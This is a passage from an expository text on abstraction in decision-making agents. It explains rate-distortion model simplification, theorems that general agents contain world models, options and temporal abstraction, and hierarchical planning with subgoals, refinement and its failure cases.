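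*Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) applies this idea to whole environments, using rate-distortion theory, the study of how few bits can describe something to a given accuracy. The agent starts with a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. It then looks for a simplified environment that reveals as little as possible about the real one while keeping the expected distortion at or below a limit *D*. Distortion here is the largest squared difference between the two environments' Bellman updates, over a chosen set of policies and value functions. The *rate*, R(D), is the minimum number of bits the simplified environment must reveal about the real one to stay within that limit.

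Suppose the agent acts in *K* episodes of *H* steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1. Its expected total regret is then at most

√(Γ × K × R(D)) + 2KH√D.

The first term is the regret from learning the simplified environment. It grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so its average per episode shrinks toward zero. The second term is the regret from the simplification itself, which stays at 2H√*D* per episode. To keep this second term at 1 per episode when episodes last ten steps, the agent needs √*D* = 0.05, so its one-step predictions of value must typically be within about 0.05 of the truth. If the agent can hold only a fixed number of bits, we can bound its regret by inserting the smallest *D* that those bits allow into the same formula.

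Arumugam and Van Roy present their method as satisficing in Simon's sense. Their agent maximizes reward in the model, and the permanent term limits how much reward it loses in the real environment as a result. However, the formula depends on Γ, a limit on the squared regret the agent incurs per bit it learns. They assume such a limit exists and leave the proof for later work. How to compute the best simplification in a large environment is also an open question.

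An agent can ignore the less important details of its environment only if their importance falls off fast enough. In Arumugam and Van Roy's motivating example, an agent faces *N* subproblems at once, and subproblem *n* yields a reward of at most 1/*n* per step. They suggest that the agent can learn the first few and ignore the rest, which contribute a negligible amount. But with a million subproblems, the first thousand can yield up to 7.5 per step in total, and the remaining 999,000 can yield up to another 6.9. If the limit were 1/*n*² instead, the subproblems after the first thousand would add less than 0.001.

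The minimum number of bits also never falls when the sets of policies and value functions grow. Like value equivalence, this suggests that an agent with more varied tasks can simplify less.

### What a general agent cannot avoid learning

The idea that successful control requires a minimum of complexity is much older. In 1956 the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby presented his *law of requisite variety*. Suppose a regulator tries to hold an outcome steady against eight possible disturbances, each of which would produce a different outcome under any fixed response. If the regulator has only two responses, at least four different outcomes remain possible. It needs eight responses to guarantee a single outcome.

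The condition about fixed responses matters. The ring road takes four steps whether the bridge is open or closed, so a courier satisfied with four steps can use one response for both cases. Also, Ashby's law concerns how many responses an agent needs, not what it must know about their consequences.

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby went further and claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, the regulator's response is a fixed function of the state, so even a regulator that did the same thing in every state would count as a "model". They set out to prove the more informative claim that anyone who can observe how a sufficiently general agent chooses can work out how its environment behaves.

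The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. The transition probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state eventually or at the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy, so δ limits how far it can fall short. The agent must also choose its actions without randomness.

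Under these assumptions, an observer can estimate every transition probability *P* from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose a door opens with some unknown probability when a robot pushes it. The robot can satisfy its goal in two ways. It can turn left first, and then the door must open at most 30 times in 100 pushes, or it can turn right first, and then the door must open more than 30 times. The robot cannot influence the door, so its first turn shows which result its policy treats as more likely. An observer can repeat the test with numbers other than 30 to find where the robot switches from one turn to the other. If it switches near 40, the door opens about 40% of the time. More pushes give a more precise estimate but require deeper goals.

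The table gives the largest possible error for three cases.

| Goal depth (*n*) | *P* = 0.5, agent at least 90% as successful as the best | *P* = 0.5, agent at least 10% as successful | *P* = 0.001, agent at least 90% as successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.015 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 | 0.0047 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.0015 |
| 10,001 | 0.0075 | 0.022 | 0.0005 |

The estimate becomes ten times more accurate when the goals are a hundred times deeper. Even an agent with a low success rate must know a lot if its goals are deep enough. But the agent may know little about rare events. At a depth of 101, the error for a one-in-a-thousand event can be nearly five times the event's probability.

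Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action does not need to know any transition probabilities. It can choose the best action in each state without revealing how likely that action is to succeed.

They tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's requirement. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough, at least in a small environment. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves results for average performance and extends them to agents that see only part of the state. Such agents need a memory that works like a set of beliefs about what they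 cannot see.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem of Richens and colleagues in three ways. The theorem now covers agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. This method needs the limit because an agent could toss a coin between the two sides of every bet and still achieve at least half the best success rate without revealing anything. For agents that don't choose at random, a choice between two sequences is enough, such as the door opening on one push and the door staying shut on five. The theorem also holds when the agent sees only part of the state.

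The result holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. In the proof, the agent makes one meaningful choice, its first action, and then moves at random until it happens to have made the required number of attempts. It only needs to know which side of the bet is more likely to win. This works because the goals refer to the true states, whether or not the agent can see them, and because the agent isn't penalized for taking a long time. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if the agent also had to be fast.

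The main reason for caution about applying these theorems to real systems is that they rely on bets that few people would give a robot as goals, such as making a door open at most 30 times in 100 pushes. Richens and colleagues note that their proof uses only a small set of goals and that other sets would probably work too, but nobody has shown that ordinary tasks such as deliveries and repairs form such a set. The theorems also show only that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not that the agent uses this information to plan.

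### One goal or many

How much an agent has to know depends on the range of its goals. Dong and colleagues hold the goals fixed, and their theorem shows that an agent can then do well without knowing how its world works. Richens's theorem, under which an agent does need that knowledge, does not contradict this because it concerns agents with a wider range of goals. For a robot with 50 states and four actions, the table of action values for one reward function contains 200 numbers. The transition probabilities contain 9,800 independent numbers (50 × 4 × 49), so the table is generally far too small to determine them. The calculation of Grimm and colleagues implies that 50 independent value functions would determine the transition probabilities completely.

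For a general-purpose agent, this weakens the premise that few features matter. The robot from the previous section could ignore ten features of its building, such as whether a certain window was open, and so reduce 51,200 states to 50. If someone asks it to deliver parcels only while that window is open, the feature becomes relevant. Once other requests depend on the remaining nine features, the robot needs all 51,200 states to handle all its tasks.

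Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. This fits Simon's scissors, because a designer who uses extra computing power to widen an agent's range of tasks also increases how much the agent must know.

Still, the robot doesn't have to think about everything it knows at once. For the job with the window, it can ignore the other nine features and plan with 100 states (the original 50, each with the window open or closed). The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to the robot's choices across all goals, so it is consistent with using a small model for each one. But the robot then has to find the right small model for each new goal, and the reply's second premise requires that it has enough computation to do so.

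An agent can also store many transition probabilities in little memory. A full list for 51,200 states would have about 2.6 billion entries for each action. But if the ten features change independently of one another and of the robot, the agent needs only two numbers for each feature, the probability that it switches on and the probability that it switches off. It can compute the whole list from those 20 numbers and the 50-state model. Such savings are possible in the nearly decomposable world that Simon described, but they mostly disappear when everything affects everything else.

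An accurate model can also use coarse states if the goals do not distinguish between situations that the model merges and the merged states have stable transition probabilities of their own. The robot's 50-state map meets both conditions as long as no goal involves the windows. The theorem then applies to the 50 states and does not require the agent to know anything more detailed. Cifuentes similarly points out that if goals refer to observations instead of true states, and every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal for all such goals without knowing any of the true transition probabilities.

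Even when an agent's goals are coarse, coarse states may not be good enough. The courier's customers care only about when their parcels arrive, not about the lamp. But the chance that the bridge road takes two steps is four in five in summer and one in five in winter, so if the courier merges the two states at the depot, there is no single probability for the theorem to recover. What an agent must know in such cases is unsettled, and Cifuentes leaves open which parts of an environment an observer could reconstruct when the agent's goals refer only to what it can see.

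## Planning with actions that last many steps

Merging states gives a planner fewer situations to consider but doesn't reduce the number of decisions between the start and the goal. A robot that has reduced its map of a building to 50 states still plans every delivery one step at a time. People rarely plan this way. A traveler considering a trip to a distant city compares flying with driving, and only much later thinks about dialing a taxi company's number. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, use this example to introduce the *option*, a multi-step action that a planner can treat like a single step.

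### What an option is

An option has three parts:

- The *start set* lists the states in which the agent may begin the option.
- The *internal policy* selects the basic actions while the option is running.
- The *stopping rule* gives the probability that the option ends in each state it reaches.

For example, a robot might have an option for docking with its battery charger. It can start the option wherever the charger is in sight, the internal policy steers toward the charger, and the option ends when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. The designer doesn't have to work out how to dock from the other end of the building, because the option can't start there. A basic action is also an option, one that always ends after one step.

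To choose among options, the agent needs the value of each state when it lets every option run to its end. This value satisfies a version of the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over *o* of E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k + γ^k V(s′) ]

Here *s* is the current state and *o* is any option that can start there. The option lasts *k* steps, yields the rewards r₁ to r_k and ends in state s′. E is the average over all random outcomes, including *k* and s′. The equation differs from the one for single steps mainly in the factor γ^k. If an option takes ten steps, the agent multiplies the value of the state it reaches by γ¹⁰.

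The courier's two roads were options in this sense. The bridge road's summer value of 75.4 is an average over its two possible durations. Discounting by the average duration of 2.8 steps would give 74.5, which is slightly too low. The planner therefore needs the probability of each duration, as well as where the option may end.

If the models of the options are correct, an agent that plans with options obtains exactly the value it planned for. Sutton and colleagues point out that methods that merge states generally cannot guarantee this, even with correct models. However, planning with options finds only the best plan that the options allow, and a plan made of single steps may be better.

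### A corridor with doors

Suppose a robot starts in a straight corridor with a door every ten cells, and its goal is at the last door, 100 steps away. The robot can step forward or back. Its planner uses value iteration, starting with a value of zero everywhere except at the goal. Each sweep over the corridor spreads correct values back by one cell, so they reach the start after 100 sweeps.

If the robot instead has two options, "go to the next door" and "go back to the previous door", the first sweep gives correct values to all ten cells before the goal. The second sweep does the same for the ten cells before those, and the tenth reaches the start. If the robot starts and ends every option at a door, the planner can also ignore the cells between doors.

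| Planner's choices | States updated per sweep | Choices per state | Sweeps | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 100 | 2 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Door options, from every cell | 100 | 2 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Door options, from doors only | 10 | 2 | 10 | 200 |

The table slightly overstates the benefit of options. A planner that updated the cells in order, working backwards from the goal, would need only one sweep of this corridor. It would make 200 comparisons with single steps and 20 with doors, so options would reduce the number of comparisons by a factor of ten instead of a hundred. The table also leaves out the work of finding out where each option ends and how long it takes.

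Sutton and colleagues showed the same effect in a grid of four rooms connected by hallways, where a basic action moves the agent in the intended direction only two-thirds of the time. In each room the agent has two options, one for each hallway leading out. When the goal was a hallway, planning with options produced a complete optimal policy after two sweeps, while planning with basic actions still left most states with a value of zero. Each sweep with options also took less computation, because in each room the planner compared two options instead of four actions, and each option had fewer possible outcomes.

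A robot that has only the door options can never stop at a customer's home in the corridor three cells past a door, however long it plans. Sutton and colleagues met this problem when they moved the goal to the middle of a room, and they solved it by letting the planner use the basic actions as well as the hallway options. The values spread one cell at a time for two sweeps, until they reached a hallway, and then spread room by room. By the fourth sweep, they were close to correct everywhere.

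### When extra options slow the planner

Keeping the basic actions makes every goal reachable again, but it also gives the planner more choices to examine. A planner that searches through sequences of four basic actions has 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of length five to examine. Adding four options raises this to 8⁵ = 32,768. The options save time only if they shorten the solution enough. If a solution that took five basic actions now takes three choices, the planner examines 8³ = 512 sequences and is faster than before. If it takes four choices, the planner examines 8⁴ = 4,096 sequences and is slower. Doubling the choices from four to eight saves time only when the solution becomes more than a third shorter.

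Researchers ran into this trade-off long before they used the term "option". Early planning programs saved useful action sequences, called macros, and treated them as new actions. In *A Selective Macro-learning Algorithm and its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle*, Finkelstein and Markovitch warn that a program could save a vast number of macros, and that the extra branches can severely slow its search. Minton's *Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving* (1985) describes MORRIS, a program that kept a piece of a plan only if the piece came up often or helped with a difficult subproblem.

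Minton (1988) called this kind of difficulty the *utility problem* in his work on a different sort of knowledge, rules about which branches of a search to try. His PRODIGY system learned these rules by explanation-based learning, in which a program works out why a solution succeeded and turns the explanation into a general rule. Even a correct rule can slow the planner down, because the planner has to keep checking whether the rule applies. In *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, Minton therefore required each rule to save more time in total than the planner spent testing for it. If a test takes two milliseconds and the planner runs it at 10,000 points in a search, the rule has to save more than 20 seconds.

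Adding options can also slow down value iteration. Hauskrecht and colleagues found in 1998 that planning with a suitable set of options alone could greatly reduce computation, but planning with both options and basic actions could be much slower than planning with basic actions alone. The slowdown occurred when the planner's initial values were too high. A ten-step option discounts an inflated value ten times, while a single step discounts it only once, so the single step looks better and the planner keeps the inflated value. Adding options then cannot reduce the number of sweeps, and it makes each sweep longer. If the initial values are too low, as in the corridor, a longer option can carry a high value back from a distant state, and adding options never increases the number of sweeps.

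### What options do for a learner

An agent that learns by trial and error faces a further difficulty, because its options also affect which parts of the world it explores. *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008) tested this effect in a four-room grid with 104 states. The agent started in the upper-left room and earned a reward only at a goal near the lower-right corner. Its options led to the four doorways.

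Many earlier studies had introduced options partway through learning and reported faster progress. Jong and colleagues suspected that the speedup came from replaying stored experience, which the agents did to learn how to carry out their options and which speeds up learning by itself. After 20 episodes, they gave one agent the doorway options, with policies learned by replay. A second agent received no options but replayed the same experience the same number of times. Both agents improved sharply and by the same amount.

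Agents that had perfect doorway options from the start, usable anywhere, did worse than agents with no options. Until an agent first found the goal, it had no reason to prefer one choice to another, so it picked at random. Whenever it picked an option, it walked to a doorway, and every doorway was at least five steps from the goal. To reach the goal from there, it had to pick basic actions at least five times in a row, which happens less than 4% of the time when about half the choices are options, and those actions also had to lead in the right direction.

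Sutton and colleagues had reported the opposite in their own four rooms, where options helped from the first episode. The most likely explanation is that the two tasks differed in their details. Their first goal was a hallway and their second was only two steps from one, so an agent that kept returning to hallways was searching in the right place. Their options also led only to the hallways of the current room.

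An agent can avoid this aimless exploration by starting with high estimates of every action's value, as Dong and colleagues' agent does. Jong and colleagues found that options made no difference to agents that started this way. Even an agent with an option that led straight to the goal learned no faster, because it still had to try all the alternatives.

Options did help when they *replaced* basic actions. One agent could use only options outside the goal room and only basic actions inside it. It learned very quickly because it made decisions in fewer than 30 states instead of 104. But the designers had told it which room contained the goal. Jong and colleagues ask how an agent could discover such a restriction without first exploring the three rooms it would let the agent skip.

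These experiments measured how much experience the agents needed, so they don't show how much computation options save when a planner already has a model. But like the planning results, they suggest that an agent gains more from options that let it stop considering something else.

### Where options save the most work

The equation for options shows how much replacing single steps with options can speed up value iteration. If every option lasts at least *d* steps, each sweep multiplies the largest error in the values by γ^d or less. With γ at 0.99, a planner using single steps may need about 460 sweeps to reduce its initial error to 1%. With options that last at least ten steps, 46 sweeps are enough. This guarantee no longer holds if even one state offers a single-step action, although the planner may still be fast in practice. The values also converge only to the best that the options allow,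 so the guarantee does little to help a planner reach the customer who lives three cells past a door.

Reducing the number of sweeps helps little if the planner needs many options. Options work best in a world whose parts have few exits. Suppose a building has 100 square rooms arranged in a ten-by-ten grid. Each room has 100 cells and a door to each neighboring room, which makes 180 doors in total. A planner that works with single steps must update about 10,000 cells in each of about 200 sweeps, or about two million updates in all.

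A planner with options first works out how to reach each door from anywhere in the room. If all the rooms are identical, it can do this for one room and reuse the result everywhere. Planning for one room takes about 8,000 updates (four doors, 100 cells and about 20 sweeps). Planning a route from door to door then takes roughly another 3,600 (180 doors and 20 sweeps), for a total of less than 12,000. If the robot is rewarded only when it completes a delivery and it moves reliably, the route is also the shortest possible, because every path between rooms must go through the doors.

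If the rooms are all different, the planner has to solve each one separately, which takes 800,000 updates, a modest improvement on two million. The larger benefit comes with the next delivery, because the planner can reuse the same options. Each new goal then takes a few thousand updates, including the single steps needed in the goal's own room. An agent with many goals can therefore spread the computation spent on its options over more tasks.

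Simon's near-decomposability helps a planner by limiting the number of options it needs. Because the rooms have few doors, a robot wandering at random would rarely leave one, much as heat rarely crosses the thick walls in Simon's building. Without the walls, the robot could leave each ten-by-ten area from up to 36 cells on its edge. The planner would need an option for each of these cells and would lose most of the saving.

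Even when rooms are weakly connected in space, planning over doors alone can fail if something else carries over from room to room. Suppose the robot's battery has ten levels and the fastest route through a room uses more charge than a slower one. The best way to cross the room then depends on how much charge the robot will need later. To keep the plan optimal, the planner has to treat each door at each battery level as a separate state, so 180 doors become 1,800 states. If it considers only the doors, it ignores how the charge used in one room affects later rooms, and the plan may not be optimal.

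Recent systems apply the same idea to behaviors learned by neural networks. In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) start with a collection of trained policies and learn a model that predicts where each will take the agent over various lengths of time. The planner strings policies together by sampling a state the first might reach, then a state the second might reach from there, and so on. On long navigation and object-handling tasks, this improved performance by an average of 200% over planning with basic actions. Part of the gain may come from making fewer predictions in a row, since errors in step-by-step predictions accumulate. The comparison doesn't measure how close the plans are to the best possible ones.

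In the corridor and building examples, somebody had already chosen the doors. Abel requires a good abstraction to take little computation to find, as well as be useful for planning, but choosing the best options is itself a hard computational problem.

### Dropping an option when a better one appears

An agent that has planned with options can leave an option before it ends. The plan contains the value of every option in every state where it can start, so at each step the agent can compare the value of continuing with the value of switching to another option, and switch if that is better. Sutton and colleagues call this *interruption*.

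They proved that interruption never makes the agent worse off in any state, if the values it compares are correct. The agent's expected value rises if there is any chance that it will meet a situation where switching is better. The proof starts with an agent that interrupts once and then goes back to its old policy. This agent does at least as well as before, because it switches only when following the old policy from that point is worth more than finishing the current option. The same argument applies to each later interruption.

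In one example, a robot crosses an open area by traveling between landmarks, with one option for heading straight to each landmark. The shortest possible route takes 425 steps. The best plan that follows each option to the end takes 600 steps, or 41% more, even though it is optimal in the robot's model. If the robot can interrupt an option and turn toward the next landmark as soon as that is worthwhile, it takes 474 steps, about 12% more than the shortest route, with very little extra computation.

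Interruption can save more steps when an option ends in a state that is a poor starting point for the next one. Sutton and colleagues also simulated a mass that has to move from position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings it to rest at position 1, and another takes it from anywhere beyond 0.5 to rest at position 2. An agent that completes the first option has to brake the mass almost to a halt and then accelerate it again, which takes more than 200 steps. With interruption, the agent switches to the second option while the mass is still moving and needs 121 steps.

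An agent can even follow each option for only one step before choosing again. The options still reduce the computation needed for planning, because the agent used them to compute the values it now compares. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) reports experiments in which an agent learned with a hierarchy of tasks and then acted better by choosing again at each step.

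An agent that can interrupt its options loses less by planning in large steps, but it can only switch to another option it already has. If none of the robot's options stops three cells past the door, the robot will still walk past the customer.

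## Dividing a problem into subgoals and solving a simplified version first

Besides using options to make each step of a plan longer, a planner can cut a long problem into several short ones by choosing *subgoals*, intermediate conditions to reach on the way. With three choices at each of 20 steps, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences. Suppose the planner knows what a good solution must have achieved by steps 5, 10 and 15. This leaves four stretches of five steps, each with 3⁵ = 243 sequences. If the stretches are independent, the planner has only 4 × 243 = 972 sequences to examine.

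This calculation leaves out the work of finding the subgoals. A hierarchical planner finds them by first solving a simplified version of the problem. *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (Knoblock, 1994) discusses a robot that moves boxes between rooms and opens doors as necessary. The planner can drop the doors from its description of the problem and find a plan made up only of movements between rooms. It then puts the doors back and adds an action to open any closed door that is in the way. Each situation in the abstract plan is a subgoal for the detailed plan, and filling in the missing actions is called *refinement*.

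The doors are a detail here only because the robot can open them as it goes. If its task is to close a particular door, it may need to plan a route to that door, so the same abstraction would leave out the most important part of the problem. Knoblock's program, ALPINE, therefore builds a new hierarchy for each problem.

### From exponential to linear search

Richard Korf (1987) and Knoblock (*Search reduction in hierarchical problem solving*, 1991) calculated how much search a hierarchy can save. If a solution has *n* steps and each step offers *b* choices, a planner without a hierarchy may have to examine b^n sequences. With one abstract level, the planner can find an abstract plan of √n steps and then fill √n gaps of √n steps each. It examines at most (√n + 1) × b^√n sequences.

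Adding more levels saves more computation. The planner might start with a four-step plan, refine each step into four, and then refine each of those into four. It reaches 64 steps by solving 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 small problems. The table compares the three methods when every step offers three choices.

| Steps in the solution | Flat planner | One abstract level | As many levels as needed |
|---|---|---|---|
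| 16 | 43 million | 405 | 405 |
| 64 | 3.4 × 10³⁰ | 59,049 | 1,701 |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10¹²² | 732 million | 6,885 |

In the last column, a solution four times as long takes about four times as much work, so search effort now grows linearly with the length of the solution.

Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, list the five assumptions behind Knoblock's result:

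1. The number of levels grows with the logarithm of the solution's length.
2. Each level makes the plan longer by the same factor, which is four in the table.
3. All the small problems are the same size.
4. The final plan is the shortest possible, or at most a fixed multiple of the shortest.
5. The planner never has to revise a decision outside the small problem it is working on.

The Tower of Hanoi meets all five. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a disk on a smaller one. The most abstract version contains only the largest disk, and each level below adds the next largest. When Montgomery and Durfee timed a planner on the puzzle, using abstraction reduced the growth in its running time from exponential to linear. They also simulated a team of agents that solved the small problems in parallel, and the time grew only logarithmically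 with the solution's length.

The Tower of Hanoi makes the method look better than it is. Each additional disk doubles the length of the shortest solution, so 20 disks take more than a million moves, and even a planner whose work is linear in that length does twice as much work for each added disk. Backstrom and Jonsson (1995) consider the puzzle an unrealistic demonstration for this reason in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*. How much the method reduces search also depends on the flat planner it is compared with. In *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi* (Knoblock, 1990), the reduction was exponential compared with a breadth-first planner, which examines every short sequence of moves before any longer one. The reduction was smaller compared with a depth-first planner, which follows one line of moves as far as it can and may find a solution without examining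 most of the alternatives.

*A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* (1990) acknowledges that its assumptions are difficult to guarantee in general. Even the first often fails. The Tower of Hanoi gains a level with each added disk, but many other problems have a fixed number of natural levels. For those problems, search remains exponential, though with a much smaller exponent, as in the table's middle column.

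Hierarchies can still help when some of the assumptions fail. Knoblock tested ALPINE on robot planning and machine-shop scheduling, and ALPINE built each hierarchy in less than five seconds. His planner searched much less and found shorter plans with these hierarchies than without them. However, the flat planner was not looking for the shortest plan, so we can't tell from this comparison how close either came to the optimum.

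### Subgoals that interfere with each other

The figure of 972 sequences assumes that the stretches are independent. The standard counterexample to such independence is the *Sussman anomaly*, which the computer scientist Gerald Sussman described in the 1970s. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. A robot arm can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

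This goal has two obvious subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C", but neither is a good place to start. If the robot first puts A on B, it has to take A off again before it can move B, and it needs five moves. If it first puts B on C, it leaves A under both blocks and has to remove them to free A, which also leads to five moves. The shortest solution takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. The first and third moves serve "A on B", while the second serves "B on C", so a planner that finishes one subgoal before starting the next cannot find this solution.

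A planner can avoid the problem by solving interacting subgoals together, but it then loses much of the saving. Bacchus and Yang point out in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* that if *r* gaps of *k* steps interact, the planner may have to search through sequences of *rk* steps. In the example with four stretches, if two of them interact, the number of sequences rises from 972 to about 60,000. If three interact, it rises to 14 million, and if all four do, the number is back to the original 3.5 billion.

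Another answer is to allow interference between subgoals as long as the planner restores the ones it disturbs. Korf (1985) did this for Rubik's Cube, where you generally can't place the next piece without disturbing the ones already in place. His program stored sequences of moves that place one more piece and return the earlier pieces to their positions by the end. With these sequences it could solve any cube with hardly any search, but its solutions were far longer than necessary. Each stored sequence may be as long as the longest optimal solution, so in the worst case the whole solution is that length multiplied by the number of subgoals.

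### Abstract plans that cannot be filled in

The fifth assumption fails when an abstract plan has no workable refinement. For example, an abstract plan that ignores widths might move a box through a doorway that is too narrow. When the planner discovers this, it must return to the more abstract level and look for another plan. Bacchus and Yang say that a hierarchy has the *downward refinement property* if, whenever a problem has a solution, every abstract plan for it can be refined into a working plan. ALPINE's hierarchies guarantee that refinement leaves the conditions achieved at the abstract level unchanged, but not that every abstract plan can be refined.

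Bacchus and Yang studied how much extra search backtracking causes in a planner that has *B* ways to refine each abstract plan, where each resulting plan can be refined further with probability *p*. Suppose *B* is ten. If *p* is 1, the planner never backtracks and search is linear in the length of the solution. Search is also linear if *p* is below one in ten. The planner then makes many false starts, but on average each leads to less than one plan that can be refined further, so it soon reaches a dead end and backtracks.

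The worst cases lie in between. If *p* is one half, each plan leads to about five others that look promising, and the planner may explore all of these and their refinements before it finds that the first plan cannot work. Each additional level multiplies the number of wasted plans by about five, and the plans themselves also grow. Earlier experiments by the same researchers had shown that abstraction could make a planner slower when many abstract plans failed. *p* is rarely in the favorable region below 1/*B*, because an abstract plan usually has so many possible refinements.

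Bacchus and Yang also found that a hierarchy typically works better if the risky refinements come first, because the planner then abandons bad plans before it has put much work into them. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives similar advice about everyday planning in *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory*. He calls a constraint *taut* if it is hard to satisfy later and *slack* if it is easy. For example, someone visiting their parents for Christmas should book the flight first and can plan the trip to the airport later, since there are several easy ways to get there. A traveler who turns up at the airport on December 22 without a ticket will probably have to scrap the whole plan.

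Backstrom and Jonsson proved that a hierarchy can be disastrous even if it never forces the planner to backtrack. Their example amounts to a row of lamp pairs, each with one red lamp and one green. The planner can switch the lamps in the first pair freely. In every later pair, it can switch the red lamp only while both lamps of the previous pair are off, and the green lamp only while both are on. All the lamps are off at first, and the goal is to light both lamps in the last pair.

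With one hierarchy, the planner starts with the last red lamp, which it can light immediately because the previous pair is off. It then lights the previous pair in the same way and finishes with the last green lamp. It switches each lamp once, so 20 lamps take 20 actions.

With a second hierarchy, the planner considers the last green lamp first. To light it, the planner must light the previous pair. When it then moves on to the red lamp, it must switch the previous pair off again. Each of these changes requires the pair before that to go on and off, so the work doubles with every pair. The plan for 20 lamps has 2,046 actions, and the one for 40 lamps has more than two million.

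Every abstract plan in both hierarchies can be filled in, and ALPINE may produce either hierarchy. A flat planner finds the short solution in a reasonable time by following a simple rule of thumb, which is to use actions already in the plan before adding new ones. The second hierarchy misses that solution because it fixes the order of two actions before considering what they require. It still reaches the goal, so checking only whether abstract plans can be carried out would not reveal the problem. Backstrom and Jonsson also proved that choosing the better hierarchy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

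### Committing to a plan before filling it in

In 2007, Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe proposed a remedy for failed refinements, which is to give the planner some information about what each abstract action can achieve before it works out how to carry the action out. They call this *angelic semantics*. An abstract action such as "cross the river" has many possible outcomes, but the agent itself will choose among most of them when it refines the plan. The planner can therefore treat the choice as if a helpful angel will make it, whereas a planner facing an opponent has to assume the worst.

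Calculating exactly which situations an abstract action can lead to usually takes too much computation, so the planner uses two approximations. The optimistic one includes every situation the agent could reach and perhaps some it couldn't, while the pessimistic one includes only situations it can definitely reach. In a later version, Marthi and colleagues also gave each abstract action a lower and an upper bound on its cost.

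Suppose a courier has an hour to deliver a parcel and three abstract plans to choose from:

| Abstract plan | Least possible time | Time that is certainly enough | What the planner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross by the bridge | 35 minutes | 55 minutes | Commit to it |
| Cross by the tunnel | 65 minutes | 90 minutes | Reject it with all its refinements |
| Go around | 50 minutes | 75 minutes | Refine it to find out |

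The planner can commit to the bridge without examining any streets, because at least one refinement of that plan is certain to arrive in time. Rejecting the tunnel also saves the planner from examining the many routes that lead to it. The bounds show that the bridge plan can be refined into a detailed one, even if the hierarchy as a whole lacks the downward refinement property.

The saving depends on how tight the bounds are. If they ran from ten minutes to three hours for every plan, the courier would have to refine all the plans. Somebody also has to supply the bounds, and a wrong one removes the guarantee.

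An agent that commits to the bridge may miss a faster route, because going around might take only 50 minutes. Marthi and colleagues developed one algorithm that searches until it finds the lowest-cost plan in the hierarchy and another that stops when it can guarantee a plan below a given cost. They called the second one satisficing, and it can be much faster because it doesn't have to prove that no better plan exists.

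### The best plan the hierarchy allows

As with options, the best plan within a hierarchy may be far from the best plan overall. In his work on MAXQ, Thomas Dietterich also distinguished between solving the whole hierarchy well and solving each of its parts well.

Suppose a robot has two tasks in sequence, "leave the room" and "go to the delivery point". The near door is three steps away, but it opens onto the wrong side of the building and leaves 12 more steps. The far door is six steps away and leaves only four more. The robot could also reach the delivery point through a loading hatch in seven steps in total, but the designer did not count the hatch as a way of leaving the room.

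| Standard | Route | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| Each task done as well as possible by itself (*recursively optimal*) | Near door | 15 |
| Best policy that fits the hierarchy (*hierarchically optimal*) | Far door | 10 |
| Best policy of all | Loading hatch | 7 |

More computation won't help the robot if it is already recursively optimal. It leaves the room by the fastest route and then takes the fastest route to the delivery point, so it can't do better at either task considered separately.

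The practical advantage of recursive optimality is that the robot can learn a single way to leave the room and reuse it for every errand, because the solution doesn't depend on what comes next. To choose the right door, it would have to learn different ways of leaving for different destinations, or the designer would have to divide the task into "leave by the near door" and "leave by the far door". Simon's two Milwaukee administrators faced the same difficulty when they had to split one budget.

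### Using the simplified problem as a guide

So far the planner has used its abstract plan as a first draft. It can instead use only the plan's cost, as an estimate to guide its search through the full problem. Omitting details from the simplified problem then can't make the final plan worse, but it can slow the search.

Pearl (1983), in *On the Discovery and Generation of Certain Heuristics*, illustrates this with the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three board with one empty space. It is hard to tell how many moves a position is from the solution. But if the tiles could climb over one another, each could move directly to its proper place, and the number of moves would be the sum of the tiles' distances from those places. In Pearl's example, one of the player's three possible moves leads to a position with a total distance of two, and the others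 lead to positions with a total of four. The first move therefore looks most promising, and the position it leads to is in fact two moves from the solution.

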